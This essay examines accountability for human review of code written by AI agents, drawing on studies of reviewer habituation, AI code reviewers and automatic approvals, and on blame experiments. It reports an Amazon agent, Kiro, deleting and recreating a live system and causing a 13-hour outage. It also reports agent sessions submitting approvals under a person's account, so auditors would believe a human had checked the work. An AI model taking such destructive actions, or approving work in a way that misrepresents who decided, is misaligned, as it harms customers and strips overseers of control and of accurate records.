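*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence that reviewers relax. The study compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. The people who became more approving also cut back most on comments.

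Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), accounted for the size of each change and still found that people approved more as they gained experience with agents.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code was improving, and all the agents were updated by their developers that year. A reviewer who has watched an agent improve for six months is right to approve more of its work and may have less to say about it.

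How much a reviewer is to blame depends on why she checked less. If she did so because the agent's record justified it, she made a reasonable judgment that turned out wrong once. If she had stopped paying attention, she is partly at fault, although most people would stop paying attention too after hundreds of harmless changes, and whoever designed the process could have predicted it. A company cannot tell from statistics on 400 people which kind of reviewer it employs.

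The results also seem to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that human review of merged agent code became more common. Both can be true, because a project can have a person look at more of its agents' changes while each regular reviewer looks less carefully. The studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, about when the improvement Agarwal and colleagues saw was beginning.

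Experimental results are more mixed. In Butler and colleagues' study at Microsoft, the commit message (the author's short note on a change) sometimes said that the author had used AI. This had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code. Rahman and colleagues summarise another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labelled as human or AI work. The label again made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

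So telling reviewers that AI wrote the code does not seem to make them less careful or more careful, whatever they say in surveys. Complexity harms their reviews more. The engineers at Microsoft also rated identical code as better when it was labeled as the work of a principal engineer rather than a beginner, and the effect was about the same whether or not the author had used AI. Reviewers may therefore be too lenient with an agent's code when a senior engineer submits it.

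None of these experiments had reviewers check good changes for weeks before giving them a bad one, which is when automation bias should be strongest. For now, the argument that reviewers of agents' code grow complacent rests on Yu and colleagues' field data and on evidence about people who monitor other machines.

### Judging a change without reading every line

All of this assumes that checking a change means reading it. Some companies have dropped that assumption. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid humans to review code. A more moderate view is that a person can judge a change well enough if AI reviewers and tests do most of the detailed checking.

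AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs. Yang and colleagues gave several models pull requests that had introduced confirmed bugs, without telling the models that there were bugs to find. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in public projects within its five most important comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from the same family released five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and people discovered only after the merge.

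If human reviewers had caught half of the bugs and the AI found 64.2% of the other half, the two together would have caught about 82%. That improvement would let a company expect more of a reviewer, because missing a bug is harder to excuse if she had a $3 check that would have found it and did not run it.

However, the 82% comes from adding two lists, which assumes that a person who works with an AI reviewer still finds everything she would have found alone. Yang and colleagues themselves cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems than those who did not, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to the places it mentioned. Today's models would give them better comments, but even good comments can distract a reviewer from problems the AI missed.

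The models also did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff. AI reviewers therefore struggle with much the same code as people do, where the dangers depend on facts about the rest of the system. The models also did worse on long changes and on those that mixed several kinds of edit. Agents were better than people at catching severe bugs, but people were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

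False alarms take up some of the time that AI reviewers save. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of reviews by CodeRabbit, a popular tool. Pan and colleagues tested whether other AI models could filter out review comments that sounded plausible but were wrong. The best general-purpose model they tried let 79% of the wrong comments through, although most of these were real comments that the researchers had altered to make them false. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers', in data that ends in November 2025. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests with only AI reviews were merged less often than those with only human reviews (45.2% against 68.4%), though a lower merge rate can also mean that more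 bad code was kept out.

This may be why Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. The developers with the longest queues may also have been the most likely to turn to AI. Developers rated more company support for review and more checking by submitters before they asked others to look as the most helpful strategies.

Meta has gone further and removed people from some reviews. Its system, RADAR, first applies fixed rules about which changes qualify. A statistical model then predicts how likely each change is to cause trouble, and an AI reviewer reads the code and must be at least 80% confident that it is safe. Changes that pass every stage can go in without human review, and more than 331,000 had done so by the time of the paper. They caused production incidents (failures in the live service) at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes,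 and developers had to undo them a third as often.

RADAR selects changes because they look harmless, so they should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues don't present these figures as proof that RADAR is safer than a human reviewer. In an awkwardly worded footnote, the paper adds that experts examined the incidents that did occur, and it seems to say they judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

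RADAR's risk model could help human reviewers more than the automatic approvals do. In one example from the paper, the 10% of changes it flags as riskiest include 60% of those that later cause incidents. If reviewers read only the flagged changes, then even with 3.1 times as much code being written, they would have about 0.31 times as much to read as before agents arrived, and so roughly three times as long for each line. In practice the gain would be smaller, because risky changes are probably longer than average. But the time pressure that excuses so many missed bugs would largely disappear, and a reviewer would have little excuse for missing an obvious fault in a flagged change.

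The other 40% of incident-causing changes would be merged without anyone reading them, so no reviewer could be at fault for them. They would be the predictable result of a threshold that somebody at the company chose.

Such systems also reflect their designers' assumptions about what is harmless. Meta's AI reviewer treats added logging as one sign that a change is safe. That is usually right, but the dangerous line in the invoice example added logging. A new page would probably have gone to a human reviewer for other reasons, but she would then have read the line with the same assumption.

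A test that downloaded an invoice for an invented customer and then searched the log for her address could have caught it without anybody reading the diff. Such a test takes a few minutes to write and would keep working however much code the agent produced. Rahman and colleagues' respondents seem to be moving toward this kind of check, since running code themselves ranked higher among the activities that took up their review time when an AI had written the code. But somebody has to think of searching the log, and the person most likely to do so knows that contractors can read it.

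A reviewer who relies on tests and AI reviewers therefore needs to know less about each line and more about the system around it, including what the tools check and what information they lack. If nobody told her about the contractors, she is not to blame for the leak, because reading the diff more slowly or running a better AI reviewer would probably not have prevented it. But if she had set up the contractors' access herself the month before, she knew the one fact that the agent, the tests and the AI reviewer all lacked, and it is fair to ask why she did not use it.

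## Can a reviewer refuse, and does the record show who decided?

Spotting a fault helps only if the reviewer can keep it out of the product. Whether she meets the control condition for blame depends on what she can do and what happens to her if she does it, because a company can give her every right to refuse a change and still leave her worse off for refusing.

### What a reviewer can change

The reviewer most clearly has the power to reject a particular change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes how an engineer at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes software for credit funds, ran the tests on an agent-built pull request five times. One test failed in three of the five runs, although it had passed in the automated run. The fix went in before the merge.

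The same engineer approved two other agent-built changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants something corrected has to withhold approval until it is fixed.

Even an outright refusal stops a change only if the repository requires approvals. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) read the documentation of four coding agents and of the GitHub controls that apply to their work. They found that this requirement is off until someone turns it on, and that administrators can bypass the restrictions by default. The coding-tool company Cursor lets customers give an agent the right to dismiss reviews, so an agent could dismiss a person's objection.

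An approval can also cover code that the reviewer never saw. If she approves a pull request that will merge automatically once its tests pass, anyone with write access, including an agent, can still add to it before it merges. GitHub has settings that prevent this, but according to Farrag and Saber, a company has to turn them on.

Asking for a smaller change seems to work less well than asking for a correction. In the company survey by Newman and colleagues, only 14% of developers said that authors' revisions failed to address their comments at least half the time, and more thought this had become less common than more common. But 47% said that at least half the time they had to review a pull request that was too large. 60% said this happened more often than before AI, and 13% said less often. The survey doesn't show how many of them had asked for a smaller one.

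She can also let pull requests wait. That gives her more time for each one, but it holds up her colleagues and doesn't reduce the number that arrive. Some colleagues merge without waiting for her review. In the same survey, 15% said this happened at least half the time with pull requests they had wanted to review.

The reviewer usually can't change what the agent is allowed to do. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that can hold up an agent's work until someone or something checks it, and 13 of them are settings that a customer can turn on, turn off or let certain people bypass. The repository's administrators control most of those settings. Farrag and Saber connect this with Elish's moral crumple zone, and argue that the way somebody configured the tools limits the nearest human's control more than her attention or skill does.

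### What refusing costs

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. This measure gives no credit for rejecting a pull request or for the time a reviewer spends finding out what is wrong with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the target. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull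 requests without comment.

This does not establish that the target made reviewers give in. He and colleagues found little change in output that they could tie to the date of the announcement. Most of the growth came as individual developers adopted AI tools and kept using them, which might have overwhelmed reviewers even without a target. Reviewers or submitters also still stopped some changes, as the share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before, so the extra silent approvals caused no obvious harm, though many defects never lead to a revert.

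Newman and colleagues have more direct evidence of pressure. At their company, 41% of developers felt pressed to review faster at least half the time. 42% said this happened more often than before AI, and 13% said it happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and some developers thought such counts had begun to matter more in performance reviews. A reviewer there who blocks a change may therefore lower the rating of a colleague who may soon review her own code.

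Many companies also press their developers to use AI to write code. He et al. report that the online-shop company Shopify called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. The Week (2026), citing leaked documents reported by Business Insider, reports that one division at Meta wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than 75% of their code with AI. People Matters reports that it was unclear whether such targets counted in formal performance reviews, though Meta's head of people had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would become central to performance from 2026.

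Merz (2026), a former Meta engineer, describes a stricter rule in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*. He writes that in his last months at the company he generated at least 90% of his code with AI, "which was the minimum for a decent rating". He lost his job in May 2026. Meta laid off 10% of its employees that month, according to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. He suspects that his reluctance about AI was one reason he lost his job, but says he can only speculate. This is one man's account of a former employer, and the 90% minimum may have been his own manager's rule or his impression of it. He says his new employer, another large technology company, expects him to generate all of his code with AI.

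Amazon's case shows that workers can feel pressure that their employer says it never applied. The company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Employees built a leaderboard called KiroRank, and some reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb it. Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Amazon's reply that KiroRank was a trial version used by only some employees, and that the company discouraged judging developers' productivity by their use of tokens (the units of text that AI models process). Amazon had told staff that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* they worried that managers were watching it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

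None of these targets requires anyone to approve a change. They most clearly affect submitters, who, unlike the kernel's volunteers, can no longer choose to write the invoice page by hand. They affect reviewers indirectly, by increasing the amount of code to review and making it awkward to keep sending it back.

Pressure to use AI for its own sake has eased somewhat. Fortune (2026) reports that an Amazon vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and that Uber capped its employees' spending on tokens after using up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Amazon now uses a measure called "normalised deployments", which, according to heise online, tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. If the measure counts code that reaches customers, as its name suggests, it still rewards changes that get through review.

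A reviewer can therefore usually refuse a single change, but she may not be able to refuse a large share of the queue week after week. If she notices home addresses going into the invoice log and approves the page because a colleague is in a hurry, she has a poor excuse, since refusing would only have led to an awkward conversation. Reading every change as carefully as it deserves, though, might mean missing her own targets and holding up her whole team every day. Few people could fairly expect her to do that alone, and her manager could make it unnecessary.

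### Approvals that an agent submitted

So far the reviewer has made the decision recorded under her name, even if hurriedly. At Bashi AI, an agent often submitted the approval. Manji, the startup's technical lead, studied his own engineering team, which consists of him and two software engineers. They merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and he could connect agents with 657 of them. He directed many sessions of the agent Claude Code at once. Some wrote code, while another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account, so Manji's sessions used his.

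The startup was preparing for an outside audit because clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents. To show that it controlled its software, it required every change to the main code to have a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main code met this rule, not counting routine updates by an automated account. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. His account had approved 86 pull requests since the team began working under the rule on 28 September, and an agent session had submitted every approval.

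In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. In those cases, agents had both built the change and submitted the approval, but anyone reading the record would conclude that one colleague had checked another's work.

The record can't show whether Manji or an agent decided to accept these changes. GitHub names the account that gave an approval, not whoever was using it. Saved transcripts of his agents' sessions show a session examining a pull request and then issuing the command to approve it, but not whether Manji had read the change himself. He says he made some of the decisions and had a session pass them on, and left others to sessions he had told to look for faults. He kept no note of which were which, and both kinds left the same record.

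Manji may have judged many of the 71 merged changes, so they can't all be counted as unreviewed. He says only that nobody can now establish who judged them.

The other 192 merges rested on the two engineers' approvals, and agents had a part in those too. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. On a scale of one to five, this engineer rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" a three. A person does decide here, but mostly about the agents' findings, and may miss problems the agents didn't find.

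The study covers one small firm, and the rule had been fully in force for only two weeks when the study ended. Manji was examining his own account, chose which incidents to record, and manages both engineers who answered his questions. He also found gaps in enforcement that let some changes in without the required approval or test. His figures can't show how common such approvals are elsewhere. But they are embarrassing to him, so he had little reason to exaggerate them, and they come from a team that was trying to satisfy an auditor. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

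### What the records leave out

Public projects have a related problem because their logs show who executed a merge but not who decided on it. Chung and Hassan (2026) noticed this in *Collaborator or Assistant?* when they traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. Human accounts carried out nearly all the merges, and automated accounts only 54. In 33 of those, a human had reviewed the change first, so the automated account was probably carrying out a person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person might have told the project to merge anything that passed its tests, or an agent might have decided alone, and the log would look the same.

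Manji's study suggests that the gap is wider than those 54 cases. Chung and Hassan classified accounts as human or agent by type and name, so they would have counted every approval and merge that Manji's agents made through his account as human. Strictly, they found that human accounts, not necessarily people, kept almost all authority over merging. The same may have been true of people in mid-2025, when developers opened most of these pull requests, but that is less safe to assume now.

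Farrag and Saber asked whether any other record could fill the gap. They divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to releasing the result. For each step they noted who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. They drew on 121 documents, including terms of service from seven companies. Several of those terms make users responsible for checking the AI's output, but they found no document describing a record that would show anyone had done so.

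One of their examples is a safeguard on GitHub. By default, automated workflows do not run on a pull request by GitHub's Copilot agent until a person with write access clicks a button to allow it. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the workflows will run after the click whether or not they have read it.

Cursor comes closer to what happened at Bashi AI. Its terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but it also sells a product that rates the risk of each change and can approve those below a limit the customer sets. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation to show that the record distinguishes such an approval from a person's. Cursor's automations also run with the credentials of whoever set them up, unless a team takes them over. An approval could therefore appear under the name of an engineer who configured the product months earlier and never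 saw the change.

A GitHub pull request records whether a reviewer approved it, which is how Manji could count approvals. This makes Farrag and Saber's complaint about GitHub's audit log less serious than it sounds. They say the log does not distinguish an approval from a review that only comments, and that it keeps entries for 180 days.

The researchers studied what companies publish, not what developers do, and they do not claim that the missing records have harmed anyone. When they tested eight of their claims that a document lacked something, other readers overturned five. Their broader finding, that no record shows the checking was done, held up when a second person read all the tools' documentation.

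### Answering for a delegated approval

A name on an approval may therefore belong to someone who never judged the change. A company that finds a reviewer's name beside a bad line knows which account approved it, but still has to find out what the reviewer did. The lack of a record of what she did can also hurt a careful reviewer, because she can't easily prove that she read the diff.

Suppose the reviewer of the invoice page had let an agent use her account and told it to approve any change it judged sound. The agent approves the page, and the addresses leak. She made no decision about the logging line, but she chose to let an agent make such decisions for her. She could have chosen otherwise, so under Davies's law she is accountable for that choice.

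She owes an explanation of what she told the agent to check, why she thought that was enough for a page that handles customers' data, and how she expected to notice its mistakes. "The agent approved it" is no better an answer than "the AI wrote it", an excuse Collina doesn't accept from programmers.

Whether she also deserves blame depends on how reasonable it was to delegate. The best AI reviewers now find many bugs that people miss, so it could be sensible to let one approve a change to a button's colour. It would be much harder to defend letting one approve changes to how the company stores personal data without human review.

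She may also have misled people. Under a rule that requires a second person's approval, colleagues and auditors will take her name to mean that a second person looked at the change. Letting them believe that when it isn't true is wrong, even if every change turns out to be fine. Manji plans to tell his auditor about the approvals his agents submitted, and argues that teams should say what a person's approval means. Separate accounts for agents would show which approvals an agent had submitted, but not whether a person had told it to.

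Reviewers don't always delegate freely. Manji designed his own arrangement and had the authority to change it, so he is the obvious person to explain it. An employee whose manager suggests using an agent to get through a queue too long for her to review has less choice, so her manager should answer for it too. If an administrator lets an agent approve changes across the whole company, the reviewer has delegated nothing, and whoever made that decision has to explain it, even if the approvals appear under the reviewer's name.

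## Where blame lands after a failure, and what it changes

One of the best-documented disputes over blame for a coding agent's work followed a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. One of its services went down after an agent changed a live system. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the agent had caused the outage, and Amazon replied that a person had. Nobody had to approve the change, so the case is about operators and permissions rather than a reviewer who missed a fault.

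### The Cost Explorer outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a newspaper report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it, with the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but in this case the engineers needed no approval. According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee described this outage and another as "small but entirely foreseeable".

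In a public reply, Amazon blamed the disruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the problem affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

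The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. Amazon's statements do not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agreed that the agent had an engineer's full permissions. The accounts directly contradict each other about the other outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had hit AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

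The two sides mostly disagree about which cause of the December outage to blame. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its permissions had been narrower, but an engineer working by hand with the same broad permissions might never have thought of deleting it. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and one outage can't show that they are. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

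"User error" also leaves it unclear who the user was. Somebody gave the role too many permissions, and an engineer then used it. If these were different people, the engineer may not have known how much the agent could delete, and the error belonged to whoever set up the role. Amazon has not named anyone or said it disciplined anyone. Gizmodo reported that the company had blamed human error.

Amazon's remark about Kiro's default settings could be read as evidence of a moral crumple zone. If the agent asks permission unless a user changes the default, any harm it does without asking looks like the user's fault. Elish criticised the same reasoning about certified autopilots.

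A more favourable reading is that the misconfigured access controls were a system fault, which Amazon fixed. After the outage it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder argued that this measure is hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. Peer review is consistent with Amazon's point that any tool could have caused the outage, because a second person can stop an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's, but it is less consistent with attributing the error to one user, since the mistake reached customers only because nobody else had to review it.

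Amazon does fairly well by Davies's test of whether information about the harm changed the system. The new rule applies to permissions, so it also covers engineers who had nothing to do with the outage. Amazon also introduced staff training, which changes people more than the process. It mentioned no change to Kiro itself in its replies.

The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access for an agent. Those details matter because the rule creates a new reviewer. In December, Kiro reached the live system without anyone's approval, but after a similar outage today, there might be a colleague who had approved the access. It would be fair to ask her why she agreed if she could see which role the agent would use and what that role allowed it to delete. But if she saw only a request from an engineer she trusted, the rule would mainly have given Amazon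 another person to question.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In March 2026 a similar argument broke out over Amazon's shopping website. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that four serious incidents hit the site within a week, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. A document Amazon staff prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. According to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions, someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

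Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code, and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its own systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

So Amazon again named both a person's error and a fault in its systems, this time with more weight on the systems. How far the engineer was at fault depends on whether the tool showed where its advice came from, which Amazon did not disclose. The engineer should have hesitated if they could see that the page was years old, but had much less reason to if they saw only a confident answer. In that case, it would be better to ask who was supposed to keep the wiki up to date.

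The two sides also disagreed about what Amazon changed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents that set out a temporary reset for about 335 critical retail systems, with "controlled friction" to slow down changes. Both accounts could be true if the extra steps apply to every change to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI.

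A sign-off rule and a slower release affect reviewers very differently. A sign-off rule puts a senior engineer's name on every AI-assisted change by a junior colleague. Unless she gets time to read those changes, she ends up in the position that Greiler's overloaded reviewers complain about. A slower release can limit the damage even when everybody misses the fault. If a company first tries a change on 1% of its customers, for example, a broken checkout page affects far fewer people before someone withdraws it.

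Davies's test gives a mixed result here. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, and the reset, if the reports are accurate, changed the process for at least 90 days. No public evidence shows that anyone's workload fell, and Roytburg notes that Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and 16,000 more in January. The deleted reference is harder to interpret. If it was accurate, whoever deleted it kept a possible cause from the people best placed to act on it, which is how Davies says an accountability sink works. If Amazon's account is right, the deletion was an ordinary correction of a mistake.

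### No publicly blamed reviewer

There appears to be no public record of a company disciplining, dismissing or naming a reviewer for approving agent-written code that later failed. The nearest cases involve people in other roles. At Amazon, one engineer ran an agent and another followed an AI tool's advice. Newport's senior engineer had produced the faulty features himself, and Doctorow's freelance writer was the author of his list.

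Failures are common enough that one might expect to find a case. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and they reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, a debugging company that benefits from worry about bugs, and "linked to" is loose. If only half of those reports were sound, about 120 companies in the sample would still have had such an incident within six months, and in many of them somebody had probably approved the change.

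However, companies seldom publish what happens next. According to The Stack, only about one AWS incident a year leads to a full public postmortem. A reprimand or a poor performance rating leaves no public trace, and a reviewer who loses her job has good reasons not to tell her next employer why. We therefore can't tell from the lack of known cases whether companies often blame reviewers in private or hardly ever do.

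This weakens the critics' claim but doesn't refute it. Elish could cite headlines about plant operators and pilots, and nothing comparable exists for code reviewers. Critics can still argue that the ownership rule makes reviewers easy to blame and should be changed before it does harm. But when Doctorow says the human is there "to catch the blame", he is making a claim about what actually happens, and nobody has shown that this happens to reviewers.

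Defenders of holding reviewers responsible have no better evidence. They would need cases in which doing so led to fewer later faults, and those are just as hard to find. Companies' internal incident reports could help settle both questions. A researcher with a few hundred of them could count how often companies named the approver as a cause, and how often they then changed the agent, its permissions or the amount of code each person had to review.

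### How people divide blame with a machine

Without such reports, the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read about an accident and say who was at fault. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020) used stories in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving, one as the main driver and the other as a backup who could take over.

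In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake, with no significant difference between human and machine. In other versions, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. Participants then rated the human as more to blame than the machine, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. The two comparisons involved 786 and 382 people.

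The version in which a machine drives and a human fails to step in closely resembles code review, where an agent writes a bad line and a reviewer lets it through. Participants' blame ratings for the machine combined blame for the car with blame for the company that made it. The machine's rating was about 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine. A fully self-driving car that made the same mistake alone was rated about 76.

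Awad and colleagues' results mainly support the part of Elish's metaphor in which the technology escapes blame. The team attributes the gap to people blaming the machine less when it shared control with a human, and does not claim that sharing control made people blame the human more. The ratings did not have to sum to a fixed total, so the maker could receive less blame without anyone else receiving more. On this evidence, having a reviewer might protect a tool maker's reputation even if nobody treated the reviewer unfairly.

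Participants did not blame drivers more for having the last chance to act, either. This is mildly reassuring for reviewers, who usually have the last chance to stop a change. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine did not explain the gap. But the gap disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

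A driver who fails to brake could have seen the pedestrian, so these results are not evidence about a reviewer whose diff did not show the danger, as in the invoice example. Also, nobody in the stories employed the driver or set her hours.

Later experiments have had mixed results. A 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found more blame for automated drivers than for human ones. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI, a human and the AI's developer separately. They blamed the developer most, ahead of the human (62) and the AI (59). The ratings varied a good deal between two versions of the scenario, so the developer may not always come first. Still, asking about the developer separately may stop people from overlooking it.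 *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that how much people blamed developers depended partly on how much control they thought the developers had over the AI's decision.

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame people first put on an AI. They gave 199 Americans two stories each and asked them to divide the fault, as a jury might, between the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself. They then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the other three.

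One of the stories is close to what happened at Amazon. Two small businesses, a restaurant and an electronics shop, share a server. The restaurant's owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that older records are irrelevant and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the shop, whose owner had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. Participants assigned some of the fault to the agent in 37% of the responses to this story. When the agent was no longer an option, they assigned an average of 41% of the fault to the shop owner, the victim.

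Across all four stories, 36% of participants blamed the AI at least once. Three of them initially divided the blame for another story in the same way, with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. When they had to reassign the AI's 15%, one gave all of it to the company, raising its share to 55%. Another divided it in proportion to the existing shares, so the company had 47%, the user 41% and the victim 12%. The third lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

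The headline result depends on which of these answers counts as neutral. If the neutral answer is that the company takes on all of its AI's fault, blame moved to the user or the victim in 71 of 97 responses (73%). If the neutral answer is to share that fault in proportion, blame moved in 26 of 95 (27%). For the user alone, whose position is closest to that of a developer working with an agent, the figures are about 49% and 17%. The lower figures are the better guide to bias, because people who share the AI's fault in proportion have not singled anyone out. Most participants therefore did not unfairly shift the AI's fault onto its user, though a sizeable minority did.

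Companies that apply the ownership rule also exclude the agent from blame. The experiment suggests that people near the agent will then receive more blame than they otherwise would. But participants were judging strangers and could blame only the parties in the story. In a company, a manager who knows the reviewer and set her schedule may decide who was at fault, and none of these experiments included anyone in that position.

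Developers seem willing to accept a good deal of responsibility. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, describes Seo, Deldari and Mentis's study of 30 people. The more an AI contributed to a program, the less participants felt the code was theirs, but their willingness to be accountable for it in production hardly fell. But they said this before anything had gone wrong. Camargo asks whether people would describe their part the same way after a failure, and notes that existing studies don't answer that.

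### Whether expecting blame makes people check

The practical argument for holding people responsible is that it makes them more careful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether it reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants worked on a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. They could miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice even though more reliable instruments contradicted it. The second error resembles the one Amazon described, in which its engineer acted on advice from an old wiki page.

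Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. This supports the ownership rule, but it also suggests that it matters what people are accountable for. A reviewer whose employer counts merged pull requests is accountable for speed as well as accuracy, and the two can conflict.

In the experiment, being accountable meant expecting to justify one's performance to someone else. This is closer to answerability than to blame, and nobody's job depended on it. So a company that wants careful reviews may get much of the benefit by asking reviewers to explain their approvals, without threatening to punish them. Threats also discourage honest reports, an effect that the experiment did not measure and that Google's blameless postmortems are meant to avoid.

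Telling reviewers that they are accountable may not make them more careful. In an experiment with professional pilots that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, imposing accountability from outside made no clear difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If the second explanation is right, a policy of "you merged it, you own it" will change little, because the reviewers who take it seriously were already reading the diffs.

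More recent research supports the general finding but leaves its limits unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the interface. No one seems to have repeated the 2000 experiment with people reviewing agent-written code.

The original experiment also doesn't show what happens when people have no time to check. Its participants had reliable instruments, so they could find the right answer by taking more care. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in computational pathology, notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results on the effect of time pressure, which may depend on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct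 a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. That is some reason to expect people to check less when checking is hard, though the experiment varied effort and not the time available.

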